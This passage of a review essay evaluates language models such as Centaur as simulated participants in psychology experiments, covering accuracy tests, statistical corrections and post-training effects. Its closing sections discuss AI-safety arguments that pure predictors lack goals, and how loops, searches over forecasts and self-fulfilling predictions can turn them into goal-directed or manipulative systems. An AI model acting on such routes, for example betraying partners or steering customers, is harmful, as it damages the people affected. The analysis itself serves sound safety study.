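| Take-The-Best | Earlier literature | 0.110 | 33 |
| Tallying | Earlier literature | 0.161 | 40 |

The theories found with people had an advantage because that search used these same ten experiments. The search theory came close to them without any human data.

The two standard heuristics may look worse here than they are. In the published code, a simulated participant always picks the product its heuristic favours. If the test used this code unchanged, each heuristic predicted that everyone would choose the same product in each pair. Suppose Take-The-Best identifies the more popular product in every pair, and 70% of people choose it. Its error would be 0.09, not far from its actual error of 0.110, even though it was right about every majority. The contrast theory can predict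 a split because it lets simulated people differ in how they weigh the ratings. It would be fairer to add a realistic rate of random choices to the heuristics before comparing them with the new theories.

Jagadish and colleagues argue that Centaur's flaws did little harm because a simulator needs less accuracy to choose between theories than to estimate a quantity. Suppose 70% of people choose product A and Centaur chooses it 60% of the time. If one theory predicts 80% and the other 30%, the first is closer to both people and Centaur, so the search keeps the right theory. If the theories predict 72% and 62%, the first is closer to people but the second is closer to Centaur, so the search keeps the wrong one.

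The task also suited Centaur. It resembles the product task in Psych-101. Participants get no feedback and each choice is independent of earlier ones, so the failures seen in longer simulations of learning could not develop. Jagadish and colleagues recommend switching to human participants once the theories make similar predictions or the experiments become less like Centaur's training data. They also warn that Centaur's errors could shape a theory when Gemini rewrites it, and that further comparisons with Centaur would not reveal this.

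The result comes from a single search, and it is unclear how much Centaur contributed. Gemini was trained on a great deal of psychology and might have proposed good theories regardless of the data it was given. Repeating the search with the unmodified Llama or random choices in place of Centaur would show how much the simulated participants mattered.

### Piloting a study

Simulated participants can reveal some flaws in a study even if their answers are inaccurate. In *UnexpectedParrots*, Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026) use them to find badly worded questions. Their program creates 50 fictional people who fit the target population, and a language model writes out each person's reasoning before giving that person's answer. The program then checks the design for problems, including questions that the simulated people understood in different ways.

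One draft question asked people how often, in the past 30 days, they thought they had encountered online content created or substantially changed with AI. A simulated person who knew little about AI answered "rarely", because they might not be good at recognising it. Another, who knew a lot, answered "often", because they would notice it. The question therefore mixes up how much of this content people encounter and how much they recognise. The program suggested asking about content that people believed to be AI-made, even if they could not be certain.

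Simulated participants can help find ambiguous questions even if their answers differ from real people's. Hazra and colleagues argue that a question with several incompatible readings is defective, whoever thought of the readings. The model's written reasoning can also be useful without being the real cause of its answer, and researchers have found that it often isn't. In Hazra and colleagues' comparison, simulations produced more new and higher-quality criticisms than pilots with people, at a similar or lower cost. But simulations can't show how many real participants would misread a question, so a researcher still has to decide which criticisms to act on. Centaur is unsuited to this job because it was trained to output responses, not the reasoning behind them.

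Using a pilot to pick the most promising design is more demanding, because the simulated effects have to be in roughly the right order. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in which Cui and colleagues ran language models through 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

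If one model had both of these rates, a significant result from it would not help a researcher choose designs that work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate designs have a real effect. The model would give significant results for 81 of those and 747 of the other 900, so 9.8% of the designs it selected would work, compared with 10% of designs chosen at random. This may slightly understate the models' accuracy, since some of the human studies were probably too small to detect a real effect. But significance is a poor criterion for selecting designs by simulation, because with enough simulated participants even a tiny bias becomes significant.

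The size of a simulated effect is more informative. Simulated and human effect sizes had a correlation of about 0.85 in one large collection of experiments and 0.5 in another, though the models exaggerated effects on average. Some researchers therefore propose using simulations only to rank designs. Hullman and colleagues caution that these rankings will be less precise than they appear, and that labs would have to report their simulations alongside the eventual human results to show how much less.

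### When a new price changes more than the price

In a pricing experiment, the researcher changes the price and keeps the shop, competing products and customers the same. When a language model simulates the customers, changing the price in the prompt can also change what the model predicts about details the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia (2023) demonstrated this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* by asking GPT-4o mini to fill in missing details for 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the regular price. When the current price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for competing products, and more days until the product expired.

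These guesses are sensible for real shops, but they distort the experiment. Suppose a customer buys with probability 0.6 at the price they last paid, and that probability falls by 0.2 for each extra dollar. If they last paid $5, raising the price to $6 lowers the probability to 0.4. If the model infers from the $6 price that they last paid $5.80, it predicts a probability of 0.56, and four-fifths of the effect disappears. In causal notation, the researcher wants P(purchase | do(price)), but the model may estimate P(purchase | price).

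The simulated sales were implausible as a result. Among 991 real respondents, purchases fell as prices rose, but simulated purchases first rose and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero.

Adding details to the prompt can stop the model from guessing them, but it can also make the simulation less realistic. Demographic descriptions helped somewhat. But when Gui and Toubia also stated the price of a competing product, simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola unless it cost more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often ignore competitors' prices. In another test, the researchers increased the number of facts about each person from 14 to 30, and the error fell and then rose.

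Their own solution is to tell the model that the price was random, which researchers usually hide from human participants. They also trained GPT-4o mini on the human answers for some product groups and tested it on the others. These are the average errors in the probability of a purchase (lower is better):

| Training | Tested as a customer | Tested with the design explained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
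| Human answers, customer prompt | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Human answers, design explained | 0.130 | 0.113 |

Before training on human answers, the model prompted to act as a customer predicted less accurately than a constant forecast of 50%. Training on human answers helped far more than explaining the design, and doing both worked best. Explaining the design helped more when Gui and Toubia added irrelevant Amazon shopping records to the training data. The error then rose to 0.233 for a model trained and tested with the customer prompt, but only to 0.120 for a model given the explanation in both training and testing.

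The prompt that explains the design also asks the model to be an expert who predicts customers' choices, instead of a customer. Since language models often describe a population better than they play its members, some of the improvement may come from the new role. Testing a customer prompt that mentions the random price would separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the role.

Nobody has run this test on Centaur. Its training data, Psych-101, come from experiments in which researchers set the payoffs and odds themselves, which should help it learn how people respond to them. For a treatment unlike any in Psych-101, its predictions may rely on associations Llama learned from ordinary text.

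### How often known effects appear

In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 12 published studies and scored 45 hypotheses that later research with people supports, either directly or through evidence for the same broad effect. They used ten general-purpose language models to simulate participants, with four kinds of prompt ranging from no description of the participant to a detailed life story. Each combination of model and prompt produced 6,588 simulated participants.

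One of their scores estimates the probability that the human and simulated data agree on whether an effect exists and in which direction. The best combination scored 0.589. The other score compares effect sizes. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the simulated effects are no closer to the human ones than an unrelated set would be. The best score was 0.292.

When people showed an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite one. For example, people tend to prefer a sure option when a problem presents outcomes as gains and a risky option when it presents the same outcomes as losses. The models often chose the sure option both times. Of the simulated effects in the right direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the size of the human effect. More elaborate descriptions of the participants did not reliably help. Adding life stories to demographic details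 clearly improved agreement with the human results on 15 hypotheses and clearly worsened it on 11.

The standard for effect sizes is strict, and studies with people often fail to meet it too. The original gain-and-loss study has an effect size of 1.05, while Liu and colleagues list later estimates of 0.31, 0.52 and 0.97, on slightly different scales. Two of these three are less than half the original. Scoring repeat studies with people in the same way would show how much of the mismatch comes from the models. The benchmark also used mostly small or inexpensive models and did not include Centaur, so it provides little evidence about the effects of fine-tuning on participants' choices.

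### Correcting a simulation with real answers

Hullman and colleagues discuss when simulated answers alone can support a claim about people, using two conditions from work by Ludwig and colleagues. The model must not have been trained on the relevant experiments, or its accuracy on tests will overstate its accuracy elsewhere. Its errors must also be unrelated to whatever the researcher is comparing.

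Even a very accurate model can fail the condition about errors. Suppose two equally large groups both donate $10 on average, and the model predicts $10.50 for one and $9.50 for the other. Its average error is zero, but it predicts a $1 difference that does not exist. Simulating more participants would only make the researcher more confident in this difference. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

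A researcher can't check for such errors without human data, and Meta has not disclosed exactly what text it used to train Llama, so Centaur can't be shown to meet either condition in general. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend a different approach for studies that aim to confirm an effect. The researcher collects real answers from a smaller sample and uses them to correct the simulation. In one method, called prediction-powered inference, the estimate of an average is

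θ = Ȳ − λ(f̄_n − f̄_N).

Here Ȳ is the average answer of n real people, f̄_n is the model's average prediction for the same people, and f̄_N is its average prediction for N other people the researcher has not asked. The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the model.

Suppose 200 people donate $12 on average, and the model predicts an average of $15 for them and $14 for 5,000 others from the same population. The model overestimates the sample's donations by $3, but this bias affects both predicted averages, so it cancels when the researcher subtracts one from the other. The $1 difference suggests that the 200 people happen to be slightly more generous than the population. With λ set to 1, the researcher subtracts the full $1 from $12, which gives a corrected estimate of $11. To estimate a treatment effect, the researcher can do this for each condition and take the difference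 between the corrected estimates.

The gain in precision depends mainly on the correlation r between the model's predictions and people's answers. With the best choice of λ, the n real people are worth

n / (1 − r² × N/(n + N))

people in an ordinary study. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, and the result was worth at most 11,275 human decisions. By this formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Even an unlimited number of predictions would then increase the effective sample by only 14%. A correlation of 0.7 would nearly double it.

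This method benefits from accurate predictions of individuals rather than realistic simulated people. The researcher should use the model's average prediction for each person, because sampling an answer at random adds noise and lowers the correlation with the real answers. The real participants must also represent the population of interest, or the researcher must reweight them, because a correction based on students gives an estimate for students. The correction is unreliable when there are very few real participants, and when there are many, the researcher may not need the model.

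### Whether the model explains behaviour

A model could serve all four of these uses even if it worked quite differently from the human mind. Namazova and colleagues compare a good simulator to AlphaFold, a program that accurately predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. Binz and colleagues have the larger aim of a unified theory of cognition, and they offer evidence from response times and brain recordings that Centaur resembles people in more than its choices.

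According to Hick's law, people take longer to respond when a choice is more uncertain, so Binz and colleagues used the entropies of Centaur's forecasts to predict response times. These entropies explained 87% of the variance, against 77% for the cognitive models' entropies. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo and colleagues reply that the entropies contain no information beyond the choice probabilities, so the result is just another sign that Centaur predicts choices well. They are right that it is weak evidence of shared processing, because a table of how often people chose each option would give the same entropies as a perfect forecaster, even though looking up a number is nothing like making a decision.

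The brain recordings come from 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. Binz and colleagues recorded Centaur's internal activations before each choice and after each outcome, and used regression to predict activity in each region of each person's brain. The correlation between predicted and measured activity peaked at about 0.37. Centaur's activations consistently gave better predictions than Llama's, although Centaur wasn't trained on brain data. A conventional cognitive model did much worse. In a second dataset, in which five people read sentences, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007 on average (p = 0.045).

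The correlation alone is not very informative, since Schlegelmilch and Dome predicted brain activity in another task from prompts that contained only the trial number. The comparison with Llama is better evidence, because both networks receive the same text. But Centaur's advantage has a simple explanation. Training on choices should make a network keep better track of what choices depend on, such as which option last gave a reward, and parts of the brain respond to rewards too. A network and a brain can both track rewards and still use them in very different ways.

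Da Pelo and colleagues tried to show that such correlations are easy to obtain. They gave general-purpose language models an example of activity in 14 brain regions and asked them to write down the activity at each decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had an average correlation of 0.93 with the human recordings. However, they calculated this correlation across regions at a single moment, whereas Binz and colleagues predicted how each region's activity changes over time. If one region is always more active than another, a model can score well by copying the example every time. Da Pelo and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of their result, so the result leaves Centaur's advantage over Llama unexplained.

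Their comparison of choices in the two-step task is also weaker than it looks. The general-purpose models scored between 0.54 and 0.58, close to Centaur's 0.51 (lower is better). But the documents these models retrieved listed the reward each option would give on the current trial, which participants could not know. Without this information, the two models that Da Pelo and colleagues retested scored 0.669 and 0.688, close to the 0.693 that guessing scores. The near match with Centaur is therefore poor evidence that a model can do as well without training on participants' choices.

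Their main argument, which does not depend on these experiments, is that inferring human-like mechanisms from human-like behaviour is an "ascription fallacy", because many different mechanisms can produce the same choices. They also conclude that Centaur has only one of four features of human learning in the two-step task, the ability to retain information between a choice and its outcome. It lacks a human-like limit on memory, and its weights do not change during a session. They add that it does not work out the value of a choice from where that choice is likely to lead.

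The missing memory limit is the most convincing of these differences because Centaur can recall so many digits. The other two are less certain. A network with fixed weights can still learn from outcomes in its input, and Da Pelo and colleagues used Centaur's general design to judge how it values choices, without looking for the calculation inside the network.

Bowers and colleagues consider Psych-101 a valuable resource but call Centaur a model without a theory. According to Peters, critics also object that Centaur has not faced severe tests, which are tests it would probably fail if the claims about it were false. A model could predict the choices of new participants in a familiar experiment by learning what people usually do there, so this is not a severe test of whether it works like a mind. Centaur failed a more severe test, which used lists far longer than people can remember.

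According to the rule for choosing products, people combine a count of the ratings with the opinion of the best expert. A psychologist can use this theory to work out what should happen if the best expert becomes less reliable or if two experts are equally good, and can revise a specific part of it if people behave differently. Centaur can forecast the same experiments, but a wrong forecast does not show which assumption to change. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step, and suggest searching its activations for interpretable features that could become hypotheses about people.

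Oh and Gobet make a more modest claim for their smaller models. They propose them as instruments for estimating the noise ceiling, not as explanations of how people think. For that purpose, the models only have to predict well, no matter how they do it. If a fine-tuned model predicts the same choices much better than a psychologist's theory does, the theory leaves out something predictable.

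## Predicting a choice and making one

Suppose Centaur gives B a probability of 0.7 on the next trial of the slot-machine task. A researcher can wait to see what the participant presses and then score the forecast. Alternatively, a program can draw an option at random with those odds and play it, so that the draw decides which machine pays out. Playing the sampled option is enactment, because the output is then the choice itself and has consequences. Here is what differs between the two uses and what stays the same:

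| | Forecast | Enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier choices in the transcript | The participant's | The model's own samples |
| What happens to the output | A researcher compares it with the participant's choice | A program carries out the sampled option |
| Effect of a bad output | A worse score on one response | Different payoffs and a different history from then on |
| The model's weights | The same | The same |
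| Probability of B after a given transcript | 0.7 | 0.7 |

In open-loop simulation, the model makes choices on a small scale, because each sampled press determines the next payoff. Nobody outside the simulation gains or loses anything, however, and the researcher usually treats the finished session as a forecast of how a person's session might go. The stakes are higher if the same samples serve as moves in an economic game against a real participant, or as orders placed for a customer.

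Whether an output is a mistake can also depend on how it is used. In Liu and Ding's test, the prompt instructed the participant to press J every time. A high probability for I could be a reasonable prediction that a participant who had ignored this instruction would keep ignoring it. But if a program acting for the person who gave the instruction pressed I, it would be failing to follow it.

### Forecasting what people will predict

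In the third experiment that Binz and colleagues simulated with Centaur, the participant's task is itself to predict what either other people or an artificial agent will do in four economic games. The agent's choices match people's in their overall statistics. In the participant's role, Centaur predicted people's choices correctly 64% of the time and the agent's 35% of the time. Binz and colleagues report that this mirrors the original study with human participants, by van Baar and colleagues (2022), though they show the human accuracies only as a plotted distribution.

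They present the low score as a success, because a model of people should fail where people fail. Centaur's training rewarded it for forecasting the participant's answer, which is not the same as forecasting the agent's move. Suppose the agent defects 80% of the time, but only 30% of participants expect it to. A perfect model of the participants says "defect" 30% of the time, so it is right about the agent in

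0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

of cases. Its log loss on the participants' answers is 0.61 nats, the best possible. A model that correctly gave defection a probability of 0.8 would score 1.19 on the same answers, far worse than guessing.

The score of 35% probably reflects a wrong expectation about the agent, since random guessing would be right half the time if each game has two possible moves, as the prisoner's dilemma does. People may have made this error because they look for motives. *Adolescents infer latent motives to build generalizable models of others’ behavior* describes how people work out someone's stable preferences, such as an aversion to risk, and use them to predict what that person will do in a new situation. If the artificial agent had no such motive, looking for one could lead to wrong predictions.

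This simulation is also better evidence about new experiments than the other two that Binz and colleagues ran, because Centaur probably did not train on the game. Their 2026 paper lists van Baar's study among those that Psych-201 added to Psych-101. But the two averages don't show that Centaur made the same mistakes as people. It could have mispredicted the agent in different ways and still reached a similar accuracy. Comparing its answers with people's on each trial would test this, and running the unmodified Llama would show whether training on human choices produced the effect.

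A researcher who wants to know what the agent will do should not take Centaur's answer as its best estimate of the agent's behavior. Putting the agent's moves in the double angle brackets would not solve this, because those brackets always held human responses in training, so Centaur would probably predict what a person would do in the agent's place.

The same is true of any experimental question that has a right answer. When Centaur predicts that a participant will type "ARIGCULTURE", it may well have the information needed to spell the word. Binz and colleagues found that its scores on general machine-learning benchmarks stayed stable after fine-tuning and improved on some, so learning to predict people's errors did not remove its ability to answer ordinary test questions correctly.

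### How training for good answers affects forecasts

Developers train most language models in the opposite way, by rewarding good answers. In 2026, Binz and colleagues measured how this training affects predictions of people's behavior, using Psych-201 and three families of models: Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3. Predictions were slightly worse for assistants (an average d of 0.11), reasoning models (0.14) and models that also process images (0.07). The base model predicted better than its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison.

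The gap has grown in newer models. For Qwen's instruction-following models, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Post-training now removes more of the base model's ability to predict people. The base models improved over the same generations, so the larger gap does not mean that newer assistants predict people worse than older ones did.

Binz and colleagues found that post-training also lowered accuracy, which overconfidence alone would not explain. Sharpening a forecast of 0.7 to 0.84 leaves the most likely answer unchanged, so a model that picks that answer is still right 70% of the time. Post-training must therefore also have changed which answer the models gave the highest probability.

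A short calculation shows how rewarding correct answers can do this. In a common form of the training, developers reward good answers but penalise the model for moving away from the base model. The best solution is

new probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 70% of people choose B, the base model forecasts this exactly, and the correct answer is C. If C earns one more unit of reward than B and β is 1, the probability of C rises from 0.30 to 0.54. The model now favours C, and its log loss on people's choices rises from 0.61 to 0.73, worse than a coin flip. If B is correct instead, its probability rises to 0.86 and the loss to 0.70. Accuracy stays the same in that case, so only questions that most people get wrong can explain the fall in accuracy.

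The pattern across tasks partly fits this account. The gap was largest in experiments on reasoning, where people often rely on rules of thumb that lead to wrong answers, and in experiments on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models have an advantage in the language experiments because they are models of human language. Rewards for correctness can't easily explain the decline in models that process images, though these models usually also get assistant training.

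Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, suggest a deeper conflict between predicting and acting. Llama 2 and OLMo models trained with human feedback to be assistants predicted text worse than their base models, even when the text came from conversations with assistants. Further training on the target text did not close the gap.

Li and colleagues also sampled 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and found that the assistants reused wording across answers to the same prompt. On average, the most common run of ten tokens appeared in 60% of a prompt's answers. They argue that anything that acts over many steps has to make its own future predictable, as a writer does by following an outline. A good predictor of other people's text has to remain uncertain wherever the text could go several ways.

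When an assistant continued its own text, its most likely next token had an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Its predictions were much less confident on text written by people. If the same holds for choices, a post-trained model could look suitably uncertain on real transcripts but become far too predictable in open-loop simulation, where the history consists of its own choices. Li and colleagues did not test this on choice experiments.

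Their evidence does not show that the conflict is unavoidable. The assistants were still behind the base models after the same further training, but they had also started behind, and longer training might have closed the gap. Learning to predict can also help a model act. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict how a computer system would respond to commands. The model then carried out tasks better, apparently because it worked out the result of a command before running it. In one test, the share of the system's responses that it predicted correctly rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

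A model can both predict an environment and act in it because these are answers to different questions. Predicting which key people will press and choosing the best key are harder to combine, because both use the probability of the same next token. If 70% of people press B but C is correct, the model should give B a probability of 70% to predict their choices, but favor C to choose correctly. A model can do both only if the prompt makes clear which one the user wants.

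Centaur predicts people's responses better than its base model does, even on new tasks, so further training does not have to make a model worse at predicting people. Unlike assistant training, Centaur's training rewarded matching people's responses, whether or not they were correct. Training a base model and its assistant version on Psych-101 in the same way would test Li and colleagues' idea more directly. If the assistant then predicted people as well as the base model did, its earlier training would have hidden that ability rather than destroyed it.

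### Why an exact predictor would have no goals of its own

Some AI safety researchers see prediction as a way to build powerful systems that pursue no goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI", which estimates the probability that a statement is true and does nothing else. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more formal version. The argument has four premises:

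1. For each question, the training objective is lowest at exactly one answer.
2. That answer depends only on the data and on the model's starting assumptions, and not on what happens after someone reads it.
3. Training never rewards or selects a model for the effects of its answers on the world.
4. Training brings the model to the best answers, or close enough to them.

If all four hold, the model has no choice left to make. It could steer events only by giving an answer other than the single best one, which would worsen its score. The 2025 paper defines a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when nothing else distinguishes them. An ordinary classifier trained with the log loss has no such preference, but it would have one if its developers arbitrarily gave one class double weight.

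A choice predictor trained with the log loss meets the premise that there is a single best answer after every history in its data, because only the true shares of people's choices give the lowest expected loss. But a history that never occurs adds nothing to the loss, so every forecast for it is equally good. The 2025 paper notes a similar gap in its own design, where a probability conditional on an impossible event is zero divided by zero, so any answer would do. It proposes rejecting such questions.

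The gap is much wider for Centaur. A Scientist AI is supposed to start with assumptions that give some probability to almost any situation, so there is one right answer even for a situation it has never seen. Centaur's training objective doesn't determine what it should predict in a new experiment, so its forecasts there depend on what Llama learned from text and on details of the training. This may be why Oh and Gobet's models agreed closely on Psych-101 but much less on new tasks.

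Centaur does better on the two premises about consequences, because it was trained on a fixed set of recordings and nothing that happened after its release could affect that training. Later users could break this condition without meaning to. If a company tries several versions of a simulated customer and keeps the one whose advice led to the highest sales, it is selecting a model for its effects on the world, which Bengio and colleagues explicitly rule out.

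No real model reaches the optimum, so the 2026 paper also considers imperfect predictors. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it would raise the risk of some specified harm above a set limit, even with a filter that withholds risky answers. The main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained, randomly initialized predictors are grouped by how well they score. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, serious harm requires a mental-health chatbot's filter to approve 100 harmful messages to each of 100 people. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

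They use that number only to illustrate the scale. The theorem does not assume independence, but it does assume that C and R are small, and neither can be computed in practice. There is little reason to treat a choice predictor's errors as independent, because a model that misjudges how people play an unfamiliar game is likely to make the same mistake in every session. Centaur's fine-tuning also starts from Llama, which has already learned to continue text by people with all sorts of aims, rather than from a random network. The 2025 paper proposes training a Scientist AI from scratch partly to avoid this.

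### People's aims in the samples

Even a perfect choice predictor would produce goal-directed behaviour if a program carried out the choices sampled from it. In the slot-machine task, people move towards the machine that pays more. If the experimenter swaps the payoffs, people eventually switch machines, and accurate samples do the same. The simulated participant therefore favours winning over losing, which counts as a goal under the 2025 definition. The predictor has no such preference, because training scores its predictions the same way whether the participant wins or loses.

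An optimal choice predictor reproduces the distribution of human choices, so its samples reflect whatever people were trying to do. Participants may want to earn points, finish early, treat a partner fairly or get even. Suppose that 30% of people in an economic game keep all the money after a partner has trusted them with it. An exact predictor that plays 1,000 such games against real partners will betray its partner in about 300. These betrayals are not prediction errors, so the theorem about rare dangerous predictors does not apply to them, because it concerns departures from the optimum.

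Training on human choices even penalizes restraint. If a model gave betrayal a probability of only 1% in this game, its log loss would be 1.39 nats instead of 0.61. Fitting people's choices better therefore means betraying the partner more often. A developer who wants a well-behaved player has to add that aim in some other way, which makes the fit worse.

The 2025 paper makes the same point about language models in general. People have goals, so a model that imitates them may infer from the text what goal a certain kind of person would have, and then write what that person would write. In a choice experiment, the history of choices can prompt this kind of inference, so after several acts of retaliation a good forecaster will predict more. When the model plays alone, it also treats its own sampled choices as evidence, so one act of retaliation drawn by chance can make the next more likely.

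Bengio and colleagues try to keep human aims out of a Scientist AI's answers by changing the training data. If someone writes on a web page that a drug is safe, the data record that someone wrote this, and the model has to estimate separately whether it is true. When asked about the drug, the model should then give that estimate instead of a likely human reply.

This separates facts from what people say about them, but the model still covers human choices. "This participant will press B" is also a statement about the world, and a good Scientist AI should give it a probability of 0.7, just as Centaur does. Bengio and colleagues argue that one could in principle also recover ordinary next-word forecasts from their predictor. Anyone who can query it could therefore build a simulated participant by sampling from its answers. They accept that a system can be an agent even if the predictor inside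 it is not.

### Forecasts that nobody carries out

The best reply to these concerns is that a model can accurately predict betrayal, greed, revenge and deceit without engaging in them, provided researchers only read its probabilities. Researchers can do a good deal of useful work this way without drawing samples, such as finding choices that a theory fails to explain or making a survey estimate more precise.

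The reply is sound regarding the model's own aims, but it depends on how people use the model, which is easy to change. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into the next question. Researchers already use this loop for open-loop simulation. It is harmless in the slot-machine task because the player can only press one of two keys in a program. The paper treats the range of available actions as one of three ingredients of dangerous agency, along with intelligence and goals. Connecting the same loop to a bank account would expand that range without changing the model.

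A program can also pursue a goal using forecasts alone. Suppose a company wants to make it hard for customers to cancel a subscription. Its program writes 1,000 versions of the cancellation page, uses a choice predictor to estimate how likely a customer is to cancel on each, and keeps the version with the lowest estimate. The goal comes from the search, since the predictor only makes forecasts and no one carries out the choices sampled from it. A psychologist looking for the experimental design with the largest effect runs the same kind of search for a better purpose.

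Publishing a forecast can also change what it is about. Suppose people are choosing between two messaging apps and want the one that others will use. If they read that most people will choose B, 80% choose B. If they read that most will choose the other app, only 20% choose B. Forecasts of 80% and 20% are then both exactly right once published. In the notation of Bengio and colleagues, a forecast q is consistent with its own effect if

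q = P(B | do(publish q)),

and here two values satisfy the equation. Accuracy can't decide between them, so the premise that every question has one best answer no longer limits what the forecaster can bring about. Bengio and colleagues would leave the decision to an explicit rule outside the predictor, which people can inspect. Participants in Psych-101 never saw Centaur's forecasts, so the problem arises only if someone shows such forecasts to the people whose choices they describe.

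### The model and the characters it plays

Another way to describe enactment is to separate the model from the character it plays. The pseudonymous writer janus argued in the essay *Simulators* (2022) that a language model trained to predict text resembles a set of physical laws more than a person. The laws determine what happens next for anyone in the simulation, but they don't share anyone's goals. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds similarly describe a chatbot as playing a part.

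Their best-known example is the game of twenty questions. A person playing it picks an object and keeps it in mind, but a language model need not settle on one. If the user reruns the end of the game several times, the model may name a different object each time, each consistent with its earlier answers. Simulated participants from a mixed population work the same way, since the early random draws determine which type of player each becomes.

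The view that a simulated player's aims belong to the character rather than the model helps explain how a model with no stake in the points can produce a player who tries to earn them. It also explains why the player's character can vary so much from one session to the next. But it doesn't make it safer to act on the model's predicted choices, because a partner who loses money to a simulated player loses the same amount whether the aim was the model's or only the character's.

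The comparison with an actor also assumes that the character is a believable person. This may be roughly true on familiar tasks, where the forecasts are close to people's real choices. In the potion game, which was new to Centaur, its simulated players differed more from the most similar real person than people usually differed from each other. Someone who lets such a model make choices in an unfamiliar setting therefore can't rely on knowledge of how people behave there to predict its choices, because the simulated player may not behave like any of them.
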